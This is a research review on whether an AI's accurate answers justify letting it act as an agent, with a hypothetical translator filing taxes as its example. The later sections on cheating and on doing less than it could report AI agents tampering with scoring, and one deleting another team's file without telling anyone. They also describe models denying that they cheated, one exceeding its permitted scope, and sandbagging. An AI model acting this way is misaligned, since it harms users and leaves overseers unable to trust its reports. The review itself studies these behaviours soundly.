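In another study, Longoni and colleagues told some participants that a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help. These participants expected fewer errors (4.30) than people who judged an algorithm working alone (5.39), and about as few as those who judged a person (4.60). Longoni and colleagues argue that when a person is involved, people stop seeing the system as part of an alien group. A simpler explanation is that people expect a reviewer to catch mistakes, so they may have distrusted the algorithm just as much as they would have if it worked alone.

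Three of the studies also asked whether people would apply for a benefit or for consumer protection if they needed it. After reading about an algorithm that had failed elsewhere, people were less willing to apply to an agency that used an algorithm, by half a point to a full point on a seven-point scale. These algorithms process claims and decide what people receive, so willingness to apply is closer to letting a system act than anything in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. But this willingness is only a stated intention, and people who need disability benefits can't choose who calculates them.

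### Misconduct by one AI

Judgements about integrity also spread. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked 720 Americans to read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone's work. In the other, it installed ordinary software by the normal procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely such assistants in general were to misbehave, for example by doing something illegal after someone in authority had told them not to.

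The misconduct raised this rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human ones. The difference between the two increases could have been due to chance. In a second experiment with 684 people, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. Misconduct by an AI assistant still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but misconduct by a human assistant no longer affected their opinion of humans in general.

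This is one of the few studies of carry-over in which the AI's offence was an action, and the ratings cover whether a system respects limits, which matters for delegation. But the case is extreme, because an assistant that deliberately sabotages its own office has done something much worse than getting a question wrong. We can't infer from it that an honest mistake in a tax answer would make the translator think her assistant might ignore her instructions.

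*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports four more experiments in which people generalised an AI's errors more broadly than comparable human errors. It attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes, whereas Longoni and colleagues attribute it to similarity. The difference matters for someone with only one assistant. If similarity drives the effect, she might not hold an error in one function against another that she believes works differently. If she thinks the assistant can't learn, she may expect the same error again wherever it could occur.

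### What a run of successes adds

The studies of separate systems all look at failure or misconduct. Manoli and colleagues compared a bad act with a neutral one but did not test a good one. Erlei and colleagues compared errors with the best possible performance, so their results show how much trust an AI loses by failing but not how much it gains by doing well. The gauge experiments did not measure that gain either.

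Biswas and colleagues' participants saw the AI perform both well and badly, but fitting a single slope means assuming that success and failure carry over equally. Their data could separate the two effects. Each task came first for a third of participants, whose beliefs before seeing the AI do anything provide a neutral baseline for that task. If people who came from the picture questions started the next task above its baseline, success carried over. If only those who came from grammar differed from the baseline, by starting lower, the carryover came mostly from failure.

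Failures should affect beliefs more than successes do, even among people who reason perfectly, because someone who already expects an AI to be right learns little when it is. The participant who began at 75%, based on four imagined answers, should rise by 5 points after a right answer and fall by 15 after a wrong one. Ten right answers in a row should raise her estimate by 18 points, to 93%, while ten wrong ones should lower it by 54, to 21%. So a larger reaction to failure doesn't by itself show that people treat AI unfairly.

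This limits how much the translator's month of good answers can carry over to filing. If she began with serious doubts and her estimate of the assistant's accuracy on questions rose from 50% to 90%, her estimate for filing would rise by 12 to 16 points, based on the measured slopes. But many people now start out expecting a well-known assistant to be right about ordinary tax questions. If she already put its accuracy at 85%, a perfect month could raise that by at most 15 points, and her estimate for filing by about 5 or 6.

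## Do people who trust the answers let the AI act?

After a month of good answers, the translator may expect her assistant to file well and still refuse to let it. Many shoppers say they would do something similar. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would hand routine shopping tasks to an AI, but only about one in ten would let it complete a purchase on its own. It is harder to tell what shoppers actually do. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* reports that OpenAI gave up processing purchases inside ChatGPT, a feature it had announced in September 2025. But hardly any merchants had joined, including only about a dozen of the millions that use Shopify, so people had little to buy.

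Someone who wants an AI's help with shopping but won't let it pay may doubt that it would choose well. Or she may think it would choose well but set a high threshold, L/(L + G), because a mistake would be expensive. Or she may want to approve her own purchases, however good the AI is. Good answers could change her mind in the first case, might in the second, and probably wouldn't in the third.

### Whom to consult and whom to let act

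Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the US and the UK to choose among three AI advisers. After measuring each person's values with a questionnaire, they showed the person all three advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The first adviser always recommended the option that fit the person's values, and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons that mattered less to the person. The third used the person's own values to argue for the opposite choice. People wanted to ask the third adviser most often (40% of the time, against 31% for the first and 29% for the second).

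Park and colleagues then described six new situations, including making an apology, donating to charity and screening job applications. For each, people said which of the three advisers they would consult and which they would let act for them, and they could answer "none of them" to either question. They chose "none of them" 12% of the time for consulting and 38% of the time for acting. They turned down 27% of offers to draft a message that they could edit before sending, but those offers involved different situations.

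People chose whether to consult an adviser and whether to let one act in the same six situations, so the 26-point gap must come from whether the adviser would be advising or acting. In at least 26% of cases, people would have consulted an adviser but let none act. Still, they let an adviser act in 62% of cases, though they had only seen it give advice on eight dilemmas.

When people did let an adviser act, they chose each of the three about a third of the time, so the one whose advice had made people consult it more had no advantage. Individuals may still have kept choosing their favourites, but the average would not show this because different people's favourites would cancel out.

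The advisers differed in their values, not their accuracy, and the dilemmas had no right answers. The experiment therefore tests whether people let an adviser act because it shares their outlook. Sharing an outlook is closer to what Mayer and colleagues called benevolence than to ability. The choices were also hypothetical, and because each person answered both questions about the same situation, people may have drawn a distinction that they would overlook in daily use.

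### What goes with wanting more automation

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person rated one scenario from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, health and personal finance, giving 2,601 ratings across 45 scenarios. The main question was how much of a task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They answered "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16% of the time. Both answers were slightly more common for personal finance, the area closest to the translator's tax return, at 17.0% and 18.7%.

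Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much of the task people wanted it to do. Each extra point of trust went with a 0.47-point rise in the amount of automation they wanted, with both measured on five-point scales. A two-point difference in trust therefore went with about one step more automation, such as "a lot" instead of "a moderate amount". People also wanted more automation if they liked the idea of the AI taking the lead, expected to save money, or had already used AI for that task. They wanted less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Privacy concerns and general attitudes to AI made no reliable difference once the researchers had accounted for the other factors.

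All three views of carry-over would predict the link with trust, because the survey asked how much people trusted an agent to do the same task they were thinking of handing over, not how much they trusted its answers. Even for a single task, the correlation doesn't show that trust came first. Someone who hates booking flights may want an agent to do it and then, a few questions later, rate its trustworthiness generously. Some people also choose high numbers on every scale, which can produce a correlation too.

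The result for previous use is closer to the translator's situation. People who had used AI for a task wanted 0.16 points more automation of it than people who hadn't, about a third of the difference associated with one extra point of trust. Many of them had probably used a chatbot for advice, as she did. But the survey didn't cover how well the AI had done, and people who like to delegate are probably quicker to try AI.

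The researchers also asked people who wanted at least some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. One person wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. However, only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly mentioned review, approval or some other form of control. People may not think to require approval until they have seen an agent act without it.

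### An email sent without a preview

Pochampally and colleagues had people work with a real agent. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech gave OpenClaw the same five tasks in the same order. They had all used ChatGPT, but none of them had used OpenClaw. The agent worked with made-up documents and a test email account, so it really sent an email, but not to a real professor. After each task, students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions. These are the averages for three of them:

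| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check whether an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted beyond what she would have authorised. They distinguish this from the loss of trust that follows an error, and from the confusion pilots have felt when an autopilot did something correct but unexpected.

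The students had asked for the email, since the task was to write and send one. One of them acknowledged this but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review, in case the text needed changing. Asking an agent to email a professor is evidently different from approving the particular email it writes. If the translator told her assistant to "do my taxes", she might be just as annoyed to find it had filed a return she had never seen.

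Some of the fall in trust could also reflect a worse result, since students gave the email the lowest success rating of the five tasks. Quality explains less well why they wanted the agent to ask first. The schedule scored 0.4 to 0.5 points lower for success than the other three tasks, yet students were no keener for the agent to ask before making it. The email's success rating was another 0.6 points lower, while the wish to be asked rose by 2.1 points. Five averages aren't enough to be sure, but the email's quality probably doesn't fully explain why students wanted to be asked.

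Pochampally and colleagues think students reacted to the email because nobody could take it back and another person would see it. They argue that high stakes alone don't produce this reaction, because students were relaxed about the assignment check, which the researchers had classed as the riskiest task. But in that task the agent only said which file was the final version and didn't submit it, so the student could verify the answer before acting on it. The table therefore compares one action with several tasks that mostly produced answers, and can't show how people would have felt about an agent that handed in the assignment. The researchers acknowledge that the email and the assignment check differ in several ways.

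They also suggest that beliefs about competence may carry over from task to task while preferences about autonomy stay specific to each one. The table fits the claim about autonomy well, because students who had just seen the agent find the right deadline still wanted it to ask before sending an email. The claim about competence is more speculative, because every student used the same agent in the same order, with no comparison group to show what they would have thought of it without the earlier tasks. Trust rose from 3.10 after the email to 3.95 after the internship comparison, with no sign of the loss of trust that spread between gauges in the automation experiments. But students gave each rating after seeing the result, when they no longer needed to rely on their general impression of the agent.

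In the final survey, 14 of the 20 students said that OpenClaw was more capable than an ordinary chatbot, and 18 said that it was riskier. At least 12 must have said both, so their higher opinion of its abilities didn't make them feel safer. The study doesn't show whether the perceived risk would have stopped them from using the agent, because the researchers had told them to use it and it acted before they could object.

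### A good recommendation and permission to buy

To separate permission from the quality of advice, an experimenter has to keep the advice the same and change something else, as Shimizu and colleagues did with shopping. They took profiles from real purchase and review histories and asked 15 people to treat each profile as their own. In the starting case, the agent had found a product that suited the shopper, the product information settled her main concern, the price was normal, she could return the product, and there was no hurry. They then usually changed one of these conditions at a time. For each of 270 cases, people chose whether the agent should buy automatically, confirm first, or not buy.

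Participants most often chose "confirm first". What they allowed the agent to do changed sharply with the evidence, the returns policy, the price and the urgency, even when it recommended the same product. Participants differed in what they allowed, but each person's choices were fairly consistent. A simple model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's choices predicted that person's other choices with a median score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. A model trained on someone's choices about clothes didn't predict their choices about hotels, so people don't seem to give an agent the same level of permission for everything.

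The participants were role-playing, and nobody spent any money. Two of them also co-wrote the paper, though leaving them out didn't change the main patterns. The results show that people can accept a recommendation without letting the AI act on it, but not that they apply a separate standard to actions. Missing information about a product lowers the chance of success, P, and a final sale raises the loss, L, so someone who followed the threshold rule would respond to both.

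The rule can also explain why people so often want to confirm an AI's actions first. Suppose a wrong purchase would cost a shopper $40, and she could catch any mistake with a ten-second look. If she values her time at $30 an hour, the look costs her about 8 cents, so she should skip it only if the agent is right more than about 99.8% of the time. Even if many good recommendations raised her estimate of the agent's accuracy from 90% to 98%, she would still want it to ask before buying. The translator's choice is less clear-cut, because checking a tax return takes much longer than checking a pair of shoes.

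### Choosing to delegate

For *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) built a website for managing posts and users, with an AI assistant that could look things up and create, edit and delete records. Seventy-three undergraduates each worked through 16 tasks. One group could use the assistant or do things by hand as they liked, another was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible, and the third had no assistant. The assistant could actually change records, but only in a test system.

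Dizon and colleagues counted the messages people sent the assistant during each task. The average was 0.39 per task for both looking things up and deleting them, 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for editing, and these differences could have been due to chance. If people are warier of letting an AI act than of asking it questions, they should have used the assistant more for looking things up than for deleting them.

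That is weak evidence against a separate standard for action, because the students had nothing to lose by deleting a fictional user. With L close to zero, almost anyone would be willing to delegate, and convenience would decide whether they did. After each action, the website also took them straight to a page showing the result, so they could see what the assistant had done. The OpenClaw students also worked in a test environment, yet they minded the missing preview, perhaps because it was easier to imagine a professor reading a bad email than a made-up user losing an account. Counting messages is also a crude measure of delegation, because a student who needs two messages to delete something counts as delegating twice as much as one who needs only one.

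Use of the assistant varied much more between students than between types of task. Stable differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in messages, and even instructing students to rely on the assistant raised its use only modestly. Dizon and colleagues suspect that some people are generally more willing to trust machines, but they didn't measure trust, so heavy users may have trusted the assistant more or may just have disliked filling in forms.

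The quiz matches that Gor and colleagues organised had more at stake, because 23 experienced players were competing to win. Each team chose two AI agents to play with. On some questions, players and agents could buzz in as soon as they had an answer. A correct answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one could lose the team 5 and always barred the whole team from that question. A team could mute an agent, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. In one match, an agent heard a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent immediately.

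Across 387 such decisions, an agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team left it free to buzz. So people do let a more accurate AI act more often, at least when they can watch it do the same task they would be allowing it to do. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. Agents were wrong in 29.4% of their buzzes and human players in 20.0%, so an agent that buzzed first often took the question away from someone more likely to get it right.

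On other questions, the players gave their own answer, then saw both agents' suggestions, including those from a muted agent, and then settled on a final answer. A team could therefore use an agent's knowledge without trusting it to decide when to buzz. Gor and colleagues recorded 1,440 of these decisions. When players had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, they adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time.

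Players were good at judging answers they could see. According to the published abstract, Gor and colleagues found that teams missed a correct suggestion in 3.7% of cases and let a wrong one mislead them in 1.5%. Players found it harder to decide in advance whether to let an agent answer. In hindsight, they made 73% of their muting decisions too late, often after the agent had already lost them points.

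The quiz is still only a partial guide to the translator's decision. The agents' accuracy wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about the better agents may have encouraged teams to leave them on. A buzz commits the whole team, but it is still an answer to a question. The players had also watched the agents buzz, whereas the translator has never seen her assistant file anything.

### The missing experiment

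No known experiment has both varied the accuracy of an AI's answers and let people decide whether it may carry out a real action. The closest studies each leave out at least part of this:

| Study | Did the AI's accuracy vary? | Did people decide whether to delegate? | Did the AI act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* | Yes, set by the researchers | Yes | No, it answered |
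| Gor and colleagues | Yes, but not set by the researchers | Yes | It answered for the team |
| Pochampally and colleagues | No | No | Yes, with a test account |
| Dizon and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, in a test system |
| Park and colleagues | No | Hypothetically | No |
| *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* | No | Hypothetically | No |
| Shimizu and colleagues | No | In a role-play | No |

*AI & Delegation and Source Labelling* (Webb, 2026), a trial registered by a researcher at the University of New South Wales, might fill the gap. Webb planned to have 600 Australian adults choose credit cards. After four choices, half of them would learn that they had saved $31 on one choice, or could have saved $31 by choosing differently. Everyone would then make a fifth choice, see a recommendation from a "Bank Advisor", an "AI Advisor" or an unnamed source, and accept or override it.

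But the feedback is about how well people chose for themselves. It may change their confidence in their own judgement, but they can't learn from it how often the adviser is right. "Delegation" here also means accepting a recommendation, and nobody applies for a card. The registry lists no results for the trial, and none are known to have been published.

Habit Weekly's *AI's Role in Our Financial Choices*, an undated article with no named author, describes a similar experiment with 1,200 Australians. More than 48% were willing to let their bank's AI choose their credit card. According to the article, feedback on people's own choices increased this willingness by 13%, whether it praised them or pointed out savings they had missed. If that is right, people can become more willing to hand a decision to an AI without learning anything new about its accuracy.

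## Does accuracy in answers predict competence in action?

Whether the translator would be right to let her assistant file depends on how closely good answers and good actions go together in AI systems. Researchers can measure this by giving the same models two kinds of benchmark, or standard test, one made up of questions and the other of tasks to carry out with tools. The correlation between the two sets of scores is r, which users otherwise have to guess.

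### Models that answer well usually act well

Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, and it was still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

Those categories don't separate answering from acting. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) came closer by analysing a public leaderboard with twelve benchmarks. Four consist of work-like tasks, such as handling requests from a bank's customers, while most of the other eight consist of questions. Across the 96 entries with all twelve scores, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the work-like benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. If the scores follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.79 means that the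 better answerer of two randomly chosen models is also the better agent about 80% of the time. With no relationship it would be 50%, so accuracy in answers does help predict competence in action.

Zhu also found that a single common factor explained 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives a similar figure, 75% of all variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but its data came from the same leaderboard, so it does not independently confirm Zhu's result.

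It is less clear why the scores go together. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything they do, or developers may train many unrelated skills at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers slight evidence for separate skills. Several Claude models did better on agent tasks than their general level suggested, and worse on advanced maths and vision, which fits their developer's focus on agents that write code. The pattern was only borderline significant. If skills are separate, a model could answer every tax question correctly and still file returns badly in a country whose forms nobody had trained it on.

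### Models of the same age

The translator is choosing among today's assistants, where the correlation may be lower. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates its figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and those two would rank in the same order on almost any test. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the common factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the true fall could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points.

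Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, studied 15 models in use at about the same time, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They had each model's scores on seven abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, from tests that involve no actions, and records of each model doing about 97 tasks as an agent for a simulated bank. They predicted how well one developer's models would do on the bank tasks using a formula fitted to the other developers' models.

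The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.42, but with only 15 models, chance could produce a correlation that high. By the same bell-curve calculation, the model with the higher prediction would be the better agent about 64% of the time. Guessing the average score of the other developers' models was off by 8.5 points on average, and using the seven abilities gave a modest improvement, to 6.9. A formula based on how the models behaved during the banking tasks was off by 4.8 points, but it had the advantage of using data from the same sessions whose scores it was predicting.

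GLM-5.2 scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro on all seven abilities but carried out the banking tasks much better, with an overall score of 68.5 out of 100 against 54.8. Someone who had only asked the two models questions would probably have picked the weaker one for the banking tasks.

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, got much better predictions for 14 models from late 2025 and early 2026. They searched 19 benchmarks that don't involve agents for the 100 test items that best predicted scores on four agent benchmarks, and tested the predictions by leaving out one model at a time. The rank correlations between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, and the method picked the better agent of two models 84% of the time.

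Song and colleagues chose those items for their predictive power, whereas the translator asked whatever she needed to know. Of the 100 items chosen to predict how well models fix bugs in text-only code, 65 tested visual understanding. The agent tasks also differed. Song and colleagues' tasks mostly involved programming and research, while the agents in Guo and colleagues' banking tasks had to follow rules about checking identity and asking for confirmation. Either difference could explain why one study found a much stronger relationship than the other.

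Accuracy in answers may also be a poor predictor of competence in action because most models now answer well. *APTBench* (2025) found that general benchmark scores predicted agent performance poorly and differed little between models.

Some kinds of answer may predict action better than others. In an exploratory analysis, Zhu extracted three factors instead of one and found that the four work-like benchmarks all belonged mainly to the same factor. A test of graduate-level science had almost no direct link with that factor (a loading of 0.01, where 1 is roughly a perfect link), while a test of general knowledge that penalises made-up answers had a strong one (0.69). The factors are strongly correlated with each other and Zhu's own criteria favoured a single factor, so the analysis only weakly suggests that an assistant's willingness to admit it doesn't know may be better evidence about its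 actions than a correct answer to a hard question.

### Twenty steps in a row

A tax return takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can make the whole return wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time, and to succeed 90% of the time it needs about 99.5% per step. Differences in accuracy that a user would never notice in a month of asking questions can therefore determine whether an agent is usable.

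This calculation assumes that the agent never notices a mistake. Suppose instead that it catches and repairs a share c of its errors before they do any damage. Each step then succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × c.

An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs half its errors has an effective accuracy of 97.5% per step, and finishes about 60% of 20-step tasks. If it repairs four in five errors, its effective accuracy is 99%, and it finishes about 82%. Good error recovery can therefore make up for ordinary accuracy. But the agent can't undo an irreversible step, such as sending an email to the wrong client, so it has to catch those errors before it acts.

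The translator has rarely seen her assistant recover from errors, because she was the one checking its answers. Scores on other tests don't help much in predicting recovery either. Guo and colleagues found that recovering from errors and knowing when to stop were the two parts of the banking work that the seven abilities predicted worst. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest score for planning and the second-lowest for recovery. Recovery could be scored only in sessions where something had gone wrong, so these scores are fairly noisy.

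Errors are also rarely independent. An agent might make no mistakes on half its tasks and get each step right 90% of the time on the other half, perhaps because those tasks involve an unfamiliar form. Its average is still 95% per step, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks, instead of the 36% it would complete if its errors were spread evenly across tasks. For a given average, errors ruin fewer tasks when they cluster. An agent like this is also easier to use safely if its user can tell which tasks are hard.

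### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how much inconsistency single-try scores miss. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a group counted only if a model got all 16 answers right, four for each variant, the same models averaged 86%. Models should make fewer errors on everyday questions, because the test includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong.

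These results also test the multiplication rule. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its tries were independent, it would have got all 16 right for about 70% of the groups, but it did so for 92.4%. Most of its errors came from a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Multiplying a model's average accuracy across tries can therefore greatly underestimate how often it gets all of them right.

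However, getting one variant wrong barely predicted getting the others wrong. In most of the groups where a leading model made any mistake, it failed on one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. So the translator would probably learn more about her assistant by changing a detail in a question than by asking the same question again. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so she should also test it on some of her actual paperwork, since a month of typed questions would not show her whether it misreads scanned invoices.

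In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently agents perform. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times each on 165 research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They also reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail. Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another try. Most handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.

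This progress is slow partly because of how the researchers defined consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that used to fail every time and now succeeds half the time has become more useful, but its score falls from 1 to 0. The researchers meant to measure consistency separately from ability, but the translator wants an agent that succeeds consistently. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also several versions old now.

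Success rates also can't measure L, the loss from a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Two assistants might each get 95% of returns right, but one makes small arithmetic errors in the rest while the other sends the translator's bank details to a stranger.

### Cheating

An agent can also have the skill to do a task properly and take a forbidden shortcut instead. The AI security startup Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent had to free up space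 in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Kelly and colleagues tested several of the same models on their easy questions, so it is possible to compare the two:

| Model | Correct on a single try | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 8.0% |
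| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 62.8% |

The most accurate model cheated least and the least accurate cheated most, so accuracy and cheating may be loosely related. But accuracy is a poor guide to how much models differ in cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by about 4 points in accuracy but by nearly 59 points in cheating rate. Gemini 4 Neon answered more accurately than either Claude model but cheated about twice as often. Grok 4.7, which Kelly and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include, cheated in 50.9% of runs. Knowing the developer helps somewhat in predicting cheating, since the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the rates of Google's two models in the table differ almost eightfold.

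Ordinary questions can't reveal this behaviour, because answering them gives a model no chance to delete another team's file or ignore a spending limit. The translator also judges an answer only by whether it is right, but with an agent, how it gets a result matters too. Her tax return could have the correct total even if the assistant had opened her spouse's private records to find a missing figure.

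Cheating also makes the correlations between answer and agent benchmarks harder to interpret. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, warns that agents can use their tools to cheat on evaluations. Some high agent scores may therefore include tasks the agent didn't really do.

### Doing less than it could

An agent could also do worse work than it is able to. For example, a model might complete less of a coding task when told the work was for one purpose than for another, and not mention the difference. Its answers to questions like Kelly and colleagues' would not reveal this, because those questions don't state a purpose. To find out, a tester would have to keep the task the same and change only its stated purpose. The translator has only asked for help with her own taxes, so she could not have noticed such a difference.

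### Do more capable models behave better?

Some evidence suggests that conduct improves with ability. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests, the most capable model from each developer broke the fewest rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is often just a mistake. In Guo and colleagues' study, choosing the right action was one of the parts of the work that the seven abilities predicted best. This included staying within what the customer had authorised. An agent has to understand a rule and remember it at the right moment to follow it, so a more able agent should break fewer rules by accident.

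Deliberate shortcuts are different, because an agent has to be capable enough to find them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught all five of the leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Most would not admit it when asked, so a user can't rely on an agent's own account either. Newer models aren't always better behaved. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its permitted scope more often than two of its predecessors, in simulations where the testers had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards.

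Those are unusual tasks, and attacking computer systems has little in common with filling in tax forms. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks agents completed properly. Short tests of agents may also miss problems that appear only in longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. If tests of actions can miss such failures, tests of answers are even less likely to reveal them.

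### What the translator can infer about filing

Her month of correct answers is good evidence that the assistant knows the tax rules it would have to apply. It is moderate evidence that the assistant would plan the work sensibly and choose suitable steps, at least if tax returns resemble the banking tasks. It is weak evidence that the assistant would finish the whole return correctly every time, notice its own mistakes, or stop when it should. The answers are almost no evidence of whether it would respect a limit when breaking it would make the job easier, and a test of that model's conduct would be much more useful.

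Even with a perfect correlation, though, she could infer only how assistants rank, and she also needs to know how often hers would succeed. In Guo and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 ranked first both for knowledge and for choosing the right action, so a user who picked the model with the best answers would also have picked the one that chose actions best. But it scored 91.6 out of 100 for knowledge and 59.6 for choosing actions. The 32-point gap is inexact because the two scales measure different things, but a user who expected the model to act as well as it answered would have been badly wrong. The translator needs evidence from returns to find out how often her assistant gets them right.

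## Does caution about agents last with daily use?

If the translator lets her assistant file one return and nothing goes wrong, she has her first direct evidence of how well it files. After a few more, she may stop reading each return before it goes out. That could be a sensible response to its growing record, or she could have just got used to the assistant. But if she was cautious because she wants a say in what goes to the tax office under her name, even a long run of good returns shouldn't change her mind.

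Few people have had an agent file several tax returns for them. Surveys show what the public says it wants from agents, but most records of long-term use come from people who write software.

### What people say they want

The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports a survey of more than a thousand people in several parts of the world. About eight in ten preferred a system that asks before it acts in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if it works more slowly. The summary omits how the organisation recruited participants, so the figure is rough. Slowness is also easier to accept in a survey than in daily use, when people may have to answer many requests a day.

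These people trusted AI chatbots more than anyone except their family doctors, and ranked elected representatives and civil servants near the bottom. Yet almost none of them had let an AI handle their finances. This fits the view that people apply a different standard to an AI's actions than to its answers, though high stakes alone could also explain it.

The best independent survey of 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), questioned a representative sample of 3,488 US adults. Most were open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks, but they largely wanted a person to review its work. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI doing things like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. But here a hospital or an insurer would delegate the task and the patient would live with the result, so people may feel differently about an agent they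 control themselves.

According to the same survey, young adults have become more pessimistic since 2022 about whether AI will improve patients' health. Younger adults were the heavier users of AI in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, so familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people more optimistic about every use of it.

A commercial survey appears to show that people stay cautious about agents even when they use them regularly. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the company SEON surveyed 2,026 American adults and found that 68% use an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card, even for a purchase they had asked for. SEON sells fraud prevention and benefits if people worry about fraud, so its survey is at most a reason to look for better evidence.

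The 68% also looks too high. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that among people who used ChatGPT or Codex on a personal account, fewer than 1% had used Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work, in the previous four weeks. Other products can act as agents too, including ChatGPT itself, but many of SEON's respondents were probably thinking of a chatbot. If so, their discomfort doesn't show that caution lasts with weekly use of an agent.

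### Approving fewer steps

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before taking these actions by default, but users could turn the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

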